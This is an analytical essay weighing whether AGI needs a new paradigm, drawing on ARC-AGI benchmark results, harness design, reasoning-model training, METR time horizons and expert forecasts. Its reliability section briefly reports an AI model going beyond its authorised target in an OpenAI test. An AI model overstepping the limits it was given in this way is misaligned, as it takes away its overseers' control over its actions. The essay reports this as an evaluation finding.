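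Readers of *Foom & Doom 1* also disputed whether the brain's method is simple. One pointed out that evolution works step by step, so the algorithm probably consists of many innovations that were each useful on their own, and a genome has plenty of room for twenty of them. Researchers might then find a few, build a mediocre system, and need years to find the rest. Byrnes replied that a system with only some of the innovations could do only what language models can already do, so nobody would notice it until it was nearly complete.

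Another reader thought the cortex might work roughly like a transformer, and that language models lack the older brain structures beneath the cortex. If so, reaching AGI might only require adding a counterpart to those structures. Someone else noted that several alternative architectures match the transformer without clearly beating it, and took this as a sign that most gains come from scale. But the architectures could also perform similarly because the whole approach is limited.

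The most important criticism is that an inefficient version of the new method will probably come before an efficient one. Developers could combine it with language models and run it on the huge clusters that already exist. A large company would then have an expensive version that automated much of AI research more than a year before a gaming chip could train a superintelligence.

Byrnes doubts that a new method would combine well with language models. He argues that language models learn by imitation, and that someone who automatically repeated everything she heard would learn less than someone who stopped to ask what it meant. His critic answered that people learn a great deal from one another, and that a new method could surely make some use of human text. The critic also estimated that AlphaZero, which learned Go and chess by playing itself, needed 30 to 300 times as much compute to get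 from skilled human play to far beyond it.

The critic seems to have the stronger argument. If the next learning principle is as unimpressive at first as the transformer was, a small group may come up with the idea, but how soon it matters will depend heavily on compute.

### Symbols and experience

Gary Marcus argues that a mind needs explicit variables and rules as well as statistical learning, and that neural networks do not reliably acquire these variables and rules from examples. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), he described a network that learned to copy binary numbers but was trained only on even ones, which all end in 0. When he gave it an odd number, its output still ended in 0. A child who saw the same examples would have understood that the output equals the input.

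The transformer partly answers this objection, because it applies the same weights at every position and so can carry a rule from one position to another. Modern language models can also write and run programs, which gives them as many variables as they need. Marcus counts this as a success for his side, arguing in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) that such systems are already hybrids of networks and symbols. That description is fair, but it weakens his support for proposition 1. If a programming tool is enough, the change is an addition to the language model. His view requires leaving neural networks, even partly, only if symbols have to replace much of the network itself.

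Sutton objects that language models learn by imitation. In a 2025 interview with Patel, he argued that a language model learns what a person would say next, not what will happen next, and has no goal in the world by which to judge its own success. He thinks it cannot learn from experience without feedback on whether it succeeded. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), by David Silver and Sutton, instead proposes agents that learn from long streams of their own actions and the results.

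Reinforcement learning already gives language models some feedback from the results of their actions. A model that tries to prove a theorem gets feedback on whether the proof is correct, regardless of what a person would have said. Patel therefore sees imitation as a good starting point for learning from experience rather than an alternative to it. Sutton can answer that the model still stops learning when the company releases it. That makes his proposal another new learning principle and raises the problem of continual learning again. He can also point to AlphaZero, which surpassed programs that had studied human games. But AlphaZero could play millions of games against itself because the rules of Go provide a perfect simulator. Most jobs have no such simulator, so an agent would have to make many of its mistakes at the speed of the real world.

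## Tests that were expected to stop language models

If language models lack something essential, there should be tasks that people find easy and models keep failing however large they get. François Chollet, an AI researcher, published a test of this kind in 2019, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, has published two more. Language models did very badly on all three at first. They took five years to do well on the first test, about sixteen months on the second and six months on the third. What changed between failure and success matters most for proposition 1. In 2024 the change was a new stage of training, which some people count as a paradigm shift although it left the transformer in place.

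### Puzzles made of coloured grids

The first test, ARC-AGI-1, consists of small puzzles. Each puzzle shows a handful of example grids before and after a change, and the solver must then colour a new grid exactly right. In one public puzzle, green squares form outlines on a black grid, and every black area they enclose turns yellow. Areas with a gap in the outline stay black, but squares that touch only at a corner count as joined. People take about 30 seconds to solve an average puzzle.

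Chollet wanted to measure how efficiently a system acquires a skill, because a program can become very good at Go through enormous practice and still be unable to learn anything else. Each puzzle has its own rule, so remembering earlier puzzles should not help much, and it provides too few examples for statistical learning. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the puzzles require only ideas that people have from early life, such as objects and basic geometry, so knowing many facts gives no advantage.

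For years the ARC-AGI benchmark worked as Chollet intended. GPT-3 scored 0 in 2020 and GPT-4o, a far more capable model, scored 5 per cent in 2024, although a crude program that tried combinations of simple operations could reach up to 50 per cent. In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7 per cent, and 87.5 per cent with 172 times the compute. Chollet wrote in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that no amount of extra compute would have got these results from GPT-4, and that further progress would depend on new ideas.

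The comparison with GPT-4o was not quite fair, because OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on three quarters of the public training puzzles. ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training, so it did not know how much the training helped. The larger run also cost about $4,560 per puzzle, while a person would solve one for roughly $5.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but combined several rules in one puzzle. People needed about 300 seconds per puzzle. ARC Prize advertised it with the words "Scale is not enough". The best models scored 3.0 per cent in May 2025. By December, ARC Prize (2025) had verified 37.6 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent for a system that had Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly check and revise its answers. A verified score of 92.5 per cent followed in July 2026.

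### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with 135 simple video games on a 64-by-64 grid. Nobody tells the player the rules, the controls or even the goal. A player must therefore experiment, work out what the moves do, guess what counts as winning and plan how to get there. The score for each level compares the number of actions $h$ that a fairly good human player needed with the number $a$ that the model needed:

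$$\text{level score} = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

A model that takes ten times as many actions as a person therefore gets 1 per cent. Beating the human figure earns a small bonus. Later levels count for more, so a player who matched people on the first of five levels in every game and then got stuck would score about 6.7 per cent.

No model scored 1 per cent in March 2026, so even the best were failing the introductory levels or wasting many moves on them. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* described the typical failures. Models noticed what an action did without inferring a general rule, mistook a new game for one they knew, or won a level without learning why. These weaknesses did not last long, although they look like what one would expect if language models could only reuse familiar patterns.

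| Test | Early result | Later results |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 5% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 75.7% and, with more compute, 87.5% (o3, December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3.0% (May 2025) | 37.6% (Claude Opus 4.5, December 2025); 92.5% (July 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | 0.50% (Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026) | 7.8% (GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026); 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter harness | No score at launch | 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

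The phrase "humans can solve 100 per cent" means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it, which was ARC Prize's condition for keeping the game. But OpenAI estimates from the published records that the average tester would have scored 48 per cent on the public games, which are easier than the hidden ones used for official scores.

Scores rose similarly in mathematics. On FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of research-level problems, the best score was about 5 per cent when the test began in July 2025. Astra reached 98 per cent on a corrected set of 43 problems in September 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, and Epoch AI declared the test saturated.

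### What a harness does

A language model takes in and produces text, so it needs a program called a harness to play a game. The harness sends the model each new screen, passes the model's chosen move to the game and controls how much of its history the model can see. ARC Prize's Standard harness keeps a model's visible replies, so the model can leave itself notes, but drops its private reasoning after every move. The version that OpenAI examined in July also deleted the oldest part of the record once it exceeded 175,000 characters. A person playing under these conditions would have to work out the game again before each move, from a list of past moves and a few notes.

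OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent when the company kept the model's private reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it. The model also wrote only a sixth as much. OpenAI had reason to prefer the higher score, but it uses the same settings in its products. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepted such settings as fair, provided that they are available to every user and were not developed for the test.

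He had good reason to rule out harnesses built for the games. A harness that researchers had designed around a few public games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game but left it at 0 on another. Its designers had evidently supplied some of the intelligence that the model lacked.

ARC Prize now reports scores with both its Standard harness and a Provider Adapter, which uses the developer's own general memory features. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's best scores as 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to none, far above its best Standard score. TNW also warns against the popular comparison between Astra's 99.9 per cent and GPT-5.6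 Sol's 7.8 per cent, because the scores come from different harnesses. Comparing Sol's 7.8 per cent with Astra's 62.7 per cent is fair, and still shows a gain of 54.9 points in about two months.

The Standard scores contain another hint that memory was the main difficulty. Astra scored higher with no reasoning effort (35.2 per cent) than with low effort (17.5 per cent). Perhaps a model that does little private reasoning writes more of its thinking in the notes the harness keeps.

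The gap matters for proposition 1 because both scores came from the same model with the same weights. Much of the model's apparent inability to learn new games came from losing its earlier thoughts about them, which engineers could fix without retraining it. This fix hardly counts as a tweak on the ladder of changes. But Astra itself was also much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which reached only 38.3 per cent on easier games with similar memory settings.

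Some researchers quoted in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* (October 2026) attribute Astra's record scores to heavily optimised prompts. This seems mistaken for ARC-AGI-3, because the adapter, as ARC Prize describes it, preserves and condenses the model's reasoning and contains no advice about the games. They also complain that rival developers can't use OpenAI's adapter, which is a better reason to prefer the Standard harness when comparing companies.

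How the game is presented to the model also matters. In *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, Banwait (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the first level of one game in several forms. The model failed after 200 to 300 actions when it received the screen as a table of numbers. It completed the level in 12 to 24 actions when it received a picture, and in 6 when it also had a description of the layout and could run code. A person needs about 10. Banwait tried each form only once, so the exact numbers mean little, but the difference between failure and success is probably real.

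Banwait's own system combines a program that analyses the screen with a freely available model small enough to run on a single graphics chip. In November 2026 he reported an official score of 16.53 on the competition's hidden games. The first milestone winner had scored 1.21 under the same limits. He also lists several self-reported scores near 100 per cent on the public games, but these deserve little weight because a program that replays human solutions scores 100 per cent on those games. ARC Prize scheduled the results of its 2026 competition for 4 December.

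Astra's play is hard to describe as retrieval. It invented a compact shorthand for each game, with entries such as "retract10 to2" for a planned move, and recorded where objects were and how they affected one another. With the adapter and maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. LeCun argued that systems trained mainly on text would lack a usable model of the world, but Astra, a language model, built one from scratch for each game, although the games' worlds were very small. The Standard run cost about $26,000 for 55 games, or $475 each, while human testers received roughly $13 per game attempted and another $5 for each game completed.

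### How reinforcement learning lengthened the reasoning

Reasoning models are the main change between the failures of early 2024 and the successes that followed. In this training, the model writes several attempts at each problem, and a program checks the answers. In one common version of the method, the program gives attempt $i$ a reward $r_i$ of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and training then changes the weights in the direction

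$$\sum_i \left(r_i - \bar{r}\right)\nabla \log p(\text{attempt}_i)$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average reward and $\nabla \log p(\text{attempt}_i)$ is the change in the weights that would make attempt $i$ more likely. Suppose two of eight attempts are right. The average is 0.25, so training makes each right attempt more likely with a strength of 0.75 and each wrong one less likely with a strength of 0.25.

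The reward does not depend on how the model got its answer, so training also strengthens any useless steps in a correct attempt. But over many thousands of problems, training favors habits that often lead to right answers, such as checking a calculation or abandoning a bad approach. The model can then use more computation on a problem by writing more. On one grid puzzle, the standard version of Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens of reasoning and the Deep Think version used 138,000. Both solved it, so the extra computation is sometimes wasted.

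If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. For a model that succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of eight attempts is right is

$$1 - (1-p)^8$$

This is 57 per cent if $p$ is one in ten, but only about 1 in 125,000 if $p$ is one in a million. The method therefore needs a model that already succeeds occasionally, and for hard problems such models came only from years of increasingly expensive pretraining. Someone who had the idea in 2017 could have tried it on easy problems, but would probably not have seen its value. In this case at least, the discovery seems to have depended partly on more compute becoming available, contrary to proposition 2.

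### Was it a paradigm shift?

Mike Knoop, ARC Prize's other co-founder, thinks the arrival of reasoning models was about as important as that of transformers. The best evidence for this view is that language models without reasoning training still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, after several more years of growth in data and compute. Reasoning models also made their predecessors obsolete for mathematics and programming, as one would expect from a paradigm shift.

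It is less clear that reasoning models changed the basic method, since they added to it rather than replacing it. Reinforcement learning is much older than the transformer, and researchers had known since 2022 that language models do better when a prompt gets them to write out their steps. Chollet said of o3 that "architecture is everything", but he seems to have meant the design of the whole system, because OpenAI had published nothing that pointed to a new kind of network.

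Other methods also made progress on the puzzles. In the 2024 competition, a team reached 53.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 with test-time training, in which a model adjusts its weights on the examples of each new puzzle before answering. The Tiny Recursive Model, a network of only 7 million weights that repeatedly revises its answer, scored 45 per cent. CompressARC, with 76,000 weights and no pretraining, reached 20 per cent by learning each puzzle separately in about 20 minutes. So ordinary language models lacked something the puzzles required, but long reasoning was not the only way to provide it.

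These alternatives fell behind on ARC-AGI-2, though. The Tiny Recursive Model scored 8 per cent, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports a score of 24 per cent for the winning competition entry, which combined test-time training with artificial puzzles. The competitors had far less compute than the companies, so these scores do not prove that their ideas were worse.

*AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on Epoch AI's broader index of capabilities rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before, at around 15 points a year instead of 8. The faster pace has held, with the score rising 14 points a year from September 2024 to September 2026. One would expect a single lasting change of speed from a new method that every company soon adopted, and this change is about as large as the one that followed the transformer. However, OpenAI released its first reasoning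 model five months after April 2024. The April date was fitted to noisy scores and could easily be wrong by that much, but growth in spending may also have contributed to the speed-up.

"Paradigm shift" seems too strong a term for the change in method that produced reasoning models, but about right for its effects. If reasoning models count as a shift, then AI needed one, but that shift kept the transformer architecture, which was already seven years old, and the next shift may keep it too. If they don't count, ordinary progress was enough to pass tests whose designers expected it to fail. Neither answer supports the view that developers must abandon language models, though they may still need a further change for abilities the tests don't measure.

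Scores rose from 3.0 to 92.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, and from 0.50 to 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, without any publicly known invention of similar size. OpenAI credits Astra to years of research on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. That explanation sounds like steady improvement, but it is too vague to rule out a secret discovery.

### Longer tasks and reliability

METR measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has each model attempt them. Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, so METR fits a curve to each model's results to find the model's 50 per cent time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

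| Model | 50 per cent time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025) | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (late 2025) | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (tested March 2026) | At least 16 hours |

In *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, METR found that models' time horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to a fifth, and later estimates of the doubling time were around four months. The trend shows no sign of language models reaching a limit in this period.

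The latest figures are much less certain. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs some tasks that the model usually completes and some that it usually fails. Its current set has too few tasks longer than 16 hours, and METR calls any estimate above that unreliable. It also described its June figures, for GPT-5.6 Sol, as not robust. Longer tasks would help, but each one takes a skilled person days to complete, and several people must attempt it to give a dependable time.

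Success half the time is also a low standard for real work. Suppose a model has a 50 per cent chance of completing a 16-hour task and makes fatal errors at a constant rate. Then the length of task it completes 99 per cent of the time is

$$16 \times \frac{\ln 0.99}{\ln 0.5} \approx 0.23 \text{ hours}$$

or 14 minutes. The constant rate is only an assumption, but it shows how a model can be impressive on long tasks and still need someone to check nearly everything. OpenAI's research intern, which often needed people to step in, fits this description.

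Reliability includes staying within instructions as well as getting answers right. In one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time, and Astra never did. Despite this large improvement, OpenAI then abandoned the planned release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns, according to Live Science. Such improvements apparently do not carry over reliably from one model to the next.

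The new scores also provide little evidence about lasting learning. Astra learns a game in fewer moves than most people, which is strong evidence against the claim that language models can't learn quickly from experience. But it keeps what it learns in its notes and stored reasoning, not in its weights. ARC-AGI-3 scores each game separately, on first contact, so a player would get no special credit for improving from one game to the next over several months.

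### Training for the test

High scores would mean less if the models had been trained on very similar problems. While solving an ARC puzzle, Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours ARC assigns to those numbers, although its instructions never mentioned ARC or any colours. It had evidently been trained on a lot of ARC data. The ARC Prize Foundation suspects that this helped models on both grid tests, intentionally or not, but cannot tell how much.

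Keeping the test puzzles secret does not solve the problem, because a company can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers with a program and train on the reasoning that worked. The hidden puzzles then resemble ones the model has practised, so it needs to adapt much less. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation therefore made the 110 hidden games different from the 25 public ones. That makes practice less useful, but outsiders still can't inspect Astra's training data to see whether it included games of the same general kind.

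More generally, the foundation thinks reasoning models can automate a field when they have enough knowledge of it and a program can check the results exactly, whereas people can reason well about things they know little about. The tests on which models have improved fastest all have exact answers, fixed rules and a clear end. ARC Prize says its games lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world, and it does not regard Astra as AGI. A job in which the goals change, feedback takes months and nobody can agree on a score would better test the abilities that sceptics care about, but running such a test would be slow and expensive.

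ARC Prize deserves credit for making testable predictions. It expected ARC-AGI-3 to require new ideas, and guessed that models would still need far more actions than people even when they won. It has since acknowledged that Astra disproved that guess. It is now considering tests of open-ended innovation and of AI systems that improve themselves, which would give more direct evidence of whether AI can find a new paradigm.

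Nobody has yet proposed a test that both sides agree only a new paradigm could pass, and it is hard to see how anyone could. When o3 succeeded, Chollet concluded that it was a new kind of system, not that he had underrated the old kind. That is reasonable, because ordinary language models still fail the same puzzles. But a sceptic could respond to any future success by calling whatever produced it the missing paradigm. ARC Prize already describes frontier systems as increasingly neither purely deep learning nor purely symbolic, so Marcus and his opponents can both cite Astra's result as support.

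## What experts, forecasters and investors expect

There is no agreed test of whether AGI needs a new paradigm, so expert judgement carries some weight. About three quarters of the researchers who answered a 2025 survey question doubted that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. Several leaders of the field have since said that large discoveries remain to be made. These views moderately support proposition 1 but bear very little on proposition 2, because the surveys did not cover how such discoveries happen or whether faster experiments lead to them sooner.

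### What the researchers were asked

The figure of three quarters comes from a survey that AAAI, a scientific society for AI research, conducted of its community for a report on the field's future (AAAI, 2025). It received 475 responses, about a fifth of them from students. Two thirds of respondents worked mainly at universities and 19 per cent in company laboratories. Seventy-six per cent thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

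Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reported this as 76 per cent of all 475 respondents, but respondents chose which themes to answer. Just over 55 per cent answered the questions on reasoning, and 31 per cent answered those on AI with physical bodies. If the share who answered the AGI questions was in that range, about 150 to 260 people answered them, and the 76 per cent represents about 110 to 200 people.

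People who skipped a theme may also have held different views from those who answered it. AAAI's *AI Perception vs. Reality*, a chapter of the same report, warns of this bias in its own results. Of the 36 per cent who answered that theme, 79 per cent thought that the general perception of AI's abilities did not match reality, and 74 per cent thought that hype was steering research. People annoyed by hype probably had more reason to answer.

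"Current AI approaches" covers more than language models, so the respondents' doubt was in that respect broader than the Live Science headline, which narrowed the question to language models. But "scaling up" covers much less than "improving". A researcher who expected language models to reach AGI after gaining a lasting memory and better reinforcement learning could have sided with the 76 per cent and still rejected proposition 1. The respondents also answered no later than early 2025, when reasoning models were only a few months old.

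Among survey respondents who answered the questions on reasoning, 61.8 per cent estimated that symbolic methods would have to make up at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning. Francesca Rossi, then AAAI's president, similarly expects AGI, if it ever comes, to combine neural networks with structured reasoning, according to Brodsky's *Beyond big models*. She pointed out that models able to solve olympiad problems still failed at simple arithmetic. Rossi works at IBM, which published the article and has a research project on such combinations.

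Reasoning models have since become far better at mathematics while remaining mostly neural networks. They also use programs and proof checkers, which gives some support to the view of the 61.8 per cent, but these tools hardly account for half of the improvement.

### How the forecasts have aged

Researchers' opinions on AGI go out of date quickly. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), a survey of natural language processing researchers, appeared three months before ChatGPT. Only 57 per cent of respondents agreed that recent research had brought the field significantly closer to AGI, although that research included the models ChatGPT was built on.

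Forecasts in surveys of AI researchers shifted just as abruptly. According to Sarma and colleagues, between 2022 and 2023 the median date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier, and the median date for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier. Forecasts that shift this much in a year can't be very reliable.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a more regular survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. It compares the forecasts of AI experts with those of the general public and of superforecasters, people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments. In 2025, the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven famous mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar prize. A quarter of the experts put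 the chance at 81 per cent or more, and another quarter put it at 30 per cent or less.

The Riemann Hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. If the proof claimed in November 2026 is correct, AI met the forecast's target about 14 years before the deadline. The median expert would then have been right to think it more likely than not, but a 60 per cent chance spread evenly over 15 years is only about 6 per cent a year.

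The panel's survey of April and May 2026 asked about AGI directly. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines it as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they do, the experts' median date was 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 per cent, with a median date of 2047.

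The "if" is easy to overlook. Multiplying the two answers gives roughly a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2039 and a 40 per cent chance by 2050, and the total reaches 50 per cent only in about 2057. (This is approximate, because the medians may come from different people.)

The same panel did badly when it forecast METR's 80 per cent time horizon, the length of task that a model completes four times out of five. The best model stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours, so more than four fifths of the expected rise had happened in under three weeks.

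The median expert also expected 8 hours by 2030. From 3.1 hours, that takes

$$\log_2\frac{8}{3.1} \approx 1.4 \text{ doublings}$$

or less than six months at the recent pace of one doubling every four months. The median superforecaster said 2028. Both groups must have expected the trend to slow sharply, perhaps because they thought language models were near a limit. If so, their AGI dates depend partly on the same expectation.

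Some of the panel's published numbers also need careful reading. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel”* (2025) criticises an earlier question that asked forecasters what percentage of the panel would say in 2030 that progress had been "rapid". The institute reported the average answer as a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress. But someone who was certain that progress would be slow and expected 23 per cent of colleagues to disagree would have given the same answer.

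Bold forecasters have done no better than cautious ones. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* cites Elon Musk's late-2024 prediction that an AI system would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025. Jerry Tworek, who led work on reinforcement learning at OpenAI, thought in 2024 that AGI might arrive in 2025. Experts have tended to underestimate progress on tests, while people inside the companies have tended to expect that progress to amount to AGI sooner than it has. This gap would make sense if the tests leave out something important, but company leaders also have commercial reasons to name early dates.

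### Whether a shift would help or is required

Many prominent figures say that a breakthrough is still to come. Some mean that AGI would arrive sooner with one, and others mean that it will not arrive without one (proposition 1).

LeCun thinks a breakthrough is required. In February 2025, he said that merely scaling up language models would not produce human-level AI (Fortune, 2025). Sutskever nearly agrees. In his late 2025 interview with Patel, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and said the field was now returning to research, "just with big computers".

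Tworek once believed that large-scale reinforcement learning was the last missing piece for AGI. *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, describes how he watched scores climb at OpenAI without a matching gain in reliability outside the laboratory. He argues that scores are bound to rise because researchers design training tasks for the abilities they want and then test models on similar tasks. When a model fails at something new, people collect examples and retrain it, so the laboratory does the learning instead of the model. He now thinks the architecture itself must enable a model to keep learning after release. His view deserves more weight than a lifelong critic's because he helped build reasoning models and had every reason to believe in them.

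Altman's position is often misreported. In February 2025 he wrote that systems pointing towards AGI were "coming into view". In March 2026 he said he would bet that there was another architecture to find, one that would improve on transformers as much as transformers did on LSTMs, and he recommended using AI to look for it. Marcus's *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling* presents this as an admission that scaling has failed. But Altman does not use the word "need" in the remarks Marcus quotes. He could consistently believe that OpenAI knows one way to build AGI and that someone will find a cheaper one.

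By a rough estimate from the controlled comparisons, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM was equal to about four years of growth in compute. Another gain of that size, like the one he describes, would be enormously valuable to OpenAI, but if it only saved compute, AGI would come a few years later without it.

Llion Jones's company, Sakana AI, takes a similar view. In September 2026, the company wrote that it would be surprising if no major breakthroughs were left, and that even if scale alone reaches AGI, people would still want systems that use data and energy as efficiently as the brain does when learning. That demand is a good reason to fund research on such systems whether or not proposition 1 is true.

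Dario Amodei has indicated the least need for a breakthrough. At Davos in January 2025, he said he expected AI systems to be better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027, which leaves little time to find and develop a new paradigm. Sources disagree about the views of Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Brodsky's 2025 article places him among those who expect scaling to bring AGI within reach, while Marcus lists him in 2026 among those who have abandoned pure scaling. Neither quotes him on the point.

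Nearly all of these people have money at stake. Altman and Amodei must persuade investors to pay for larger data centres, while LeCun, Sutskever, Tworek and Jones run or work for companies that would have little purpose if scaling were enough.

### Lindy's law and the choice of the last shift

Alexander's estimate of the wait for the next shift, in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, rests on Lindy's law. The law follows from one assumption, that the present is equally likely to fall at any point in the wait between two shifts. If $T$ years have passed and $s$ remain, the share of the wait already over is $T/(T+s)$, and under this assumption every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The next shift comes within $t$ years if that share is at least $T/(T+t)$, so

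$$P(\text{shift within } t \text{ years}) = 1 - \frac{T}{T+t} = \frac{t}{t+T}$$

From the figures for the transformer, Alexander concludes that even people who think AGI needs a shift this large should take its arrival around 2030 seriously. The answer depends heavily on which event counts as the last shift:

| Last shift | $T$ in 2026 | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | Chance within 5 years |
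|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models, 2024 | 2 years | 8 months | 2 years | 71% |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years | 36% |
| AlexNet, 2012 | 14 years | 4.7 years | 14 years | 26% |
| Perceptron, 1958 | 68 years | 23 years | 68 years | 7% |

These rows roughly follow the ladder of changes. By this rule, someone who thinks AGI needs only one more added part should expect it very soon, while someone who thinks it requires abandoning neural networks should expect it to take decades. The rule converts a view about the size of the missing discovery into a date, but it doesn't help determine that size.

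It also rests on a single interval, although Alexander's list of landmarks contains more. He names neural networks in the 1950s, the multilayer perceptron in 1967, deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots in 2022 and reasoning models in 2024. If shifts come at random at a constant average rate of one every $m$ years, the chance of one within three years is $1-e^{-3/m}$. The five gaps since 1958 average 13 years, which gives 20 per cent. The last three average under five years, which gives 47 per cent. Alexander's 25 per cent lies between these figures, but the events on the list differ so much in size that neither average means much.

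Calendar years may also be the wrong unit, because far more people work on AI now than in 2017. If research effort grows by a steady 20 per cent a year, the nine years since the transformer contain only as much effort as 4.4 years at today's level. If Lindy's law applies to effort instead of time, there is a 50 per cent chance of a shift by the time researchers have put in that much effort again, which would take about 3.2 years. There is a 25 per cent chance of one within 1.3 years.

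Alexander makes a weaker claim. He expects discoveries to become harder as researchers use up the easy ones, roughly cancelling the growth in the number of researchers, until help from AI speeds up discovery. He therefore treats Lindy's law as an upper bound on the wait. This is too confident, because companies hired many of the new researchers to improve transformers and build products, and the number of people looking for a successor may have grown much more slowly.

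A more serious problem is that Alexander treats any advance as large as the transformer as the one that AGI needs. The next such advance might make models a hundred times cheaper to train and still leave them unable to learn on the job. If only half of all large advances would provide the missing ability, the chance that the next one provides it within three years falls from 25 to about 12 per cent. If AGI needs two separate discoveries, the wait is longer still. His main conclusion holds, since 12 per cent is far from negligible, but it does not follow from his argument that needing a new paradigm would make little difference to the date.

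### Scaling up and switching

Finding a new method is only part of the delay. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, and Alexander argues that developers spent most of that time scaling up. The data centres now exist, so a laboratory willing to bet on a discovery made in 2030 could quickly use it to train a network the size of a human brain.

Reasoning models are evidence for his view. OpenAI released its first in September 2024, and three months later o3 produced surprisingly strong results on ARC-AGI-1. But these models kept the transformer and could start from existing pretrained models. A design poorly suited to current chips, as capsule networks were, would take much longer to scale up. Rohan Anil, who helped lead the pretraining of Google's Gemini models and now works with Tworek, says that an architecture that can't run efficiently on real hardware has no practical value, however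 elegant its theory. New methods that fit today's hardware are therefore likely to scale up quickly, and researchers have a strong incentive to look only for those.

Alexander also claims that laboratories will switch paradigms when they have to. He argues that they won't risk an alternative as long as more compute keeps improving language models. If the improvement stops, he expects a few months of confusion while they try the proposals they already have, and then progress will resume from where it left off. On this view, the best forecast extends the current trend, whether or not AGI needs a new paradigm.

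This works only if one of the existing proposals is good enough. The groups that tried to train multilayer networks in the 1960s had no such proposal, and Werbos had one in the 1970s but could not get others to consider it. Today's laboratories are much richer and more eager for new ideas, so they seem unlikely to ignore a good proposal, but their money would not guarantee that one exists. Alexander's claim also implies that laboratories neglect alternatives until the crisis comes, so those alternatives would be untested at scale when they were needed most.

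The transformer fits his pattern poorly. LSTMs were still improving predictably with scale in 2017, and developers switched because the transformer was better. Laboratories may therefore adopt a successor while transformers are still improving.

### A wager on the transformer

The computer scientists Sasha Rush and Jonathan Frankle have a public wager on whether a "Transformer-like model" will still hold the best results on most benchmarked tasks in natural language processing on 1 January 2027. Traders on Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, a play-money market that mirrors the wager, put the chance at 64 per cent in April 2026, up from 56 per cent in August 2025. On a nearly identical Metaculus question, *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks*, only 16 forecasters had taken part by February 2025, and they put the chance at 90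 per cent.

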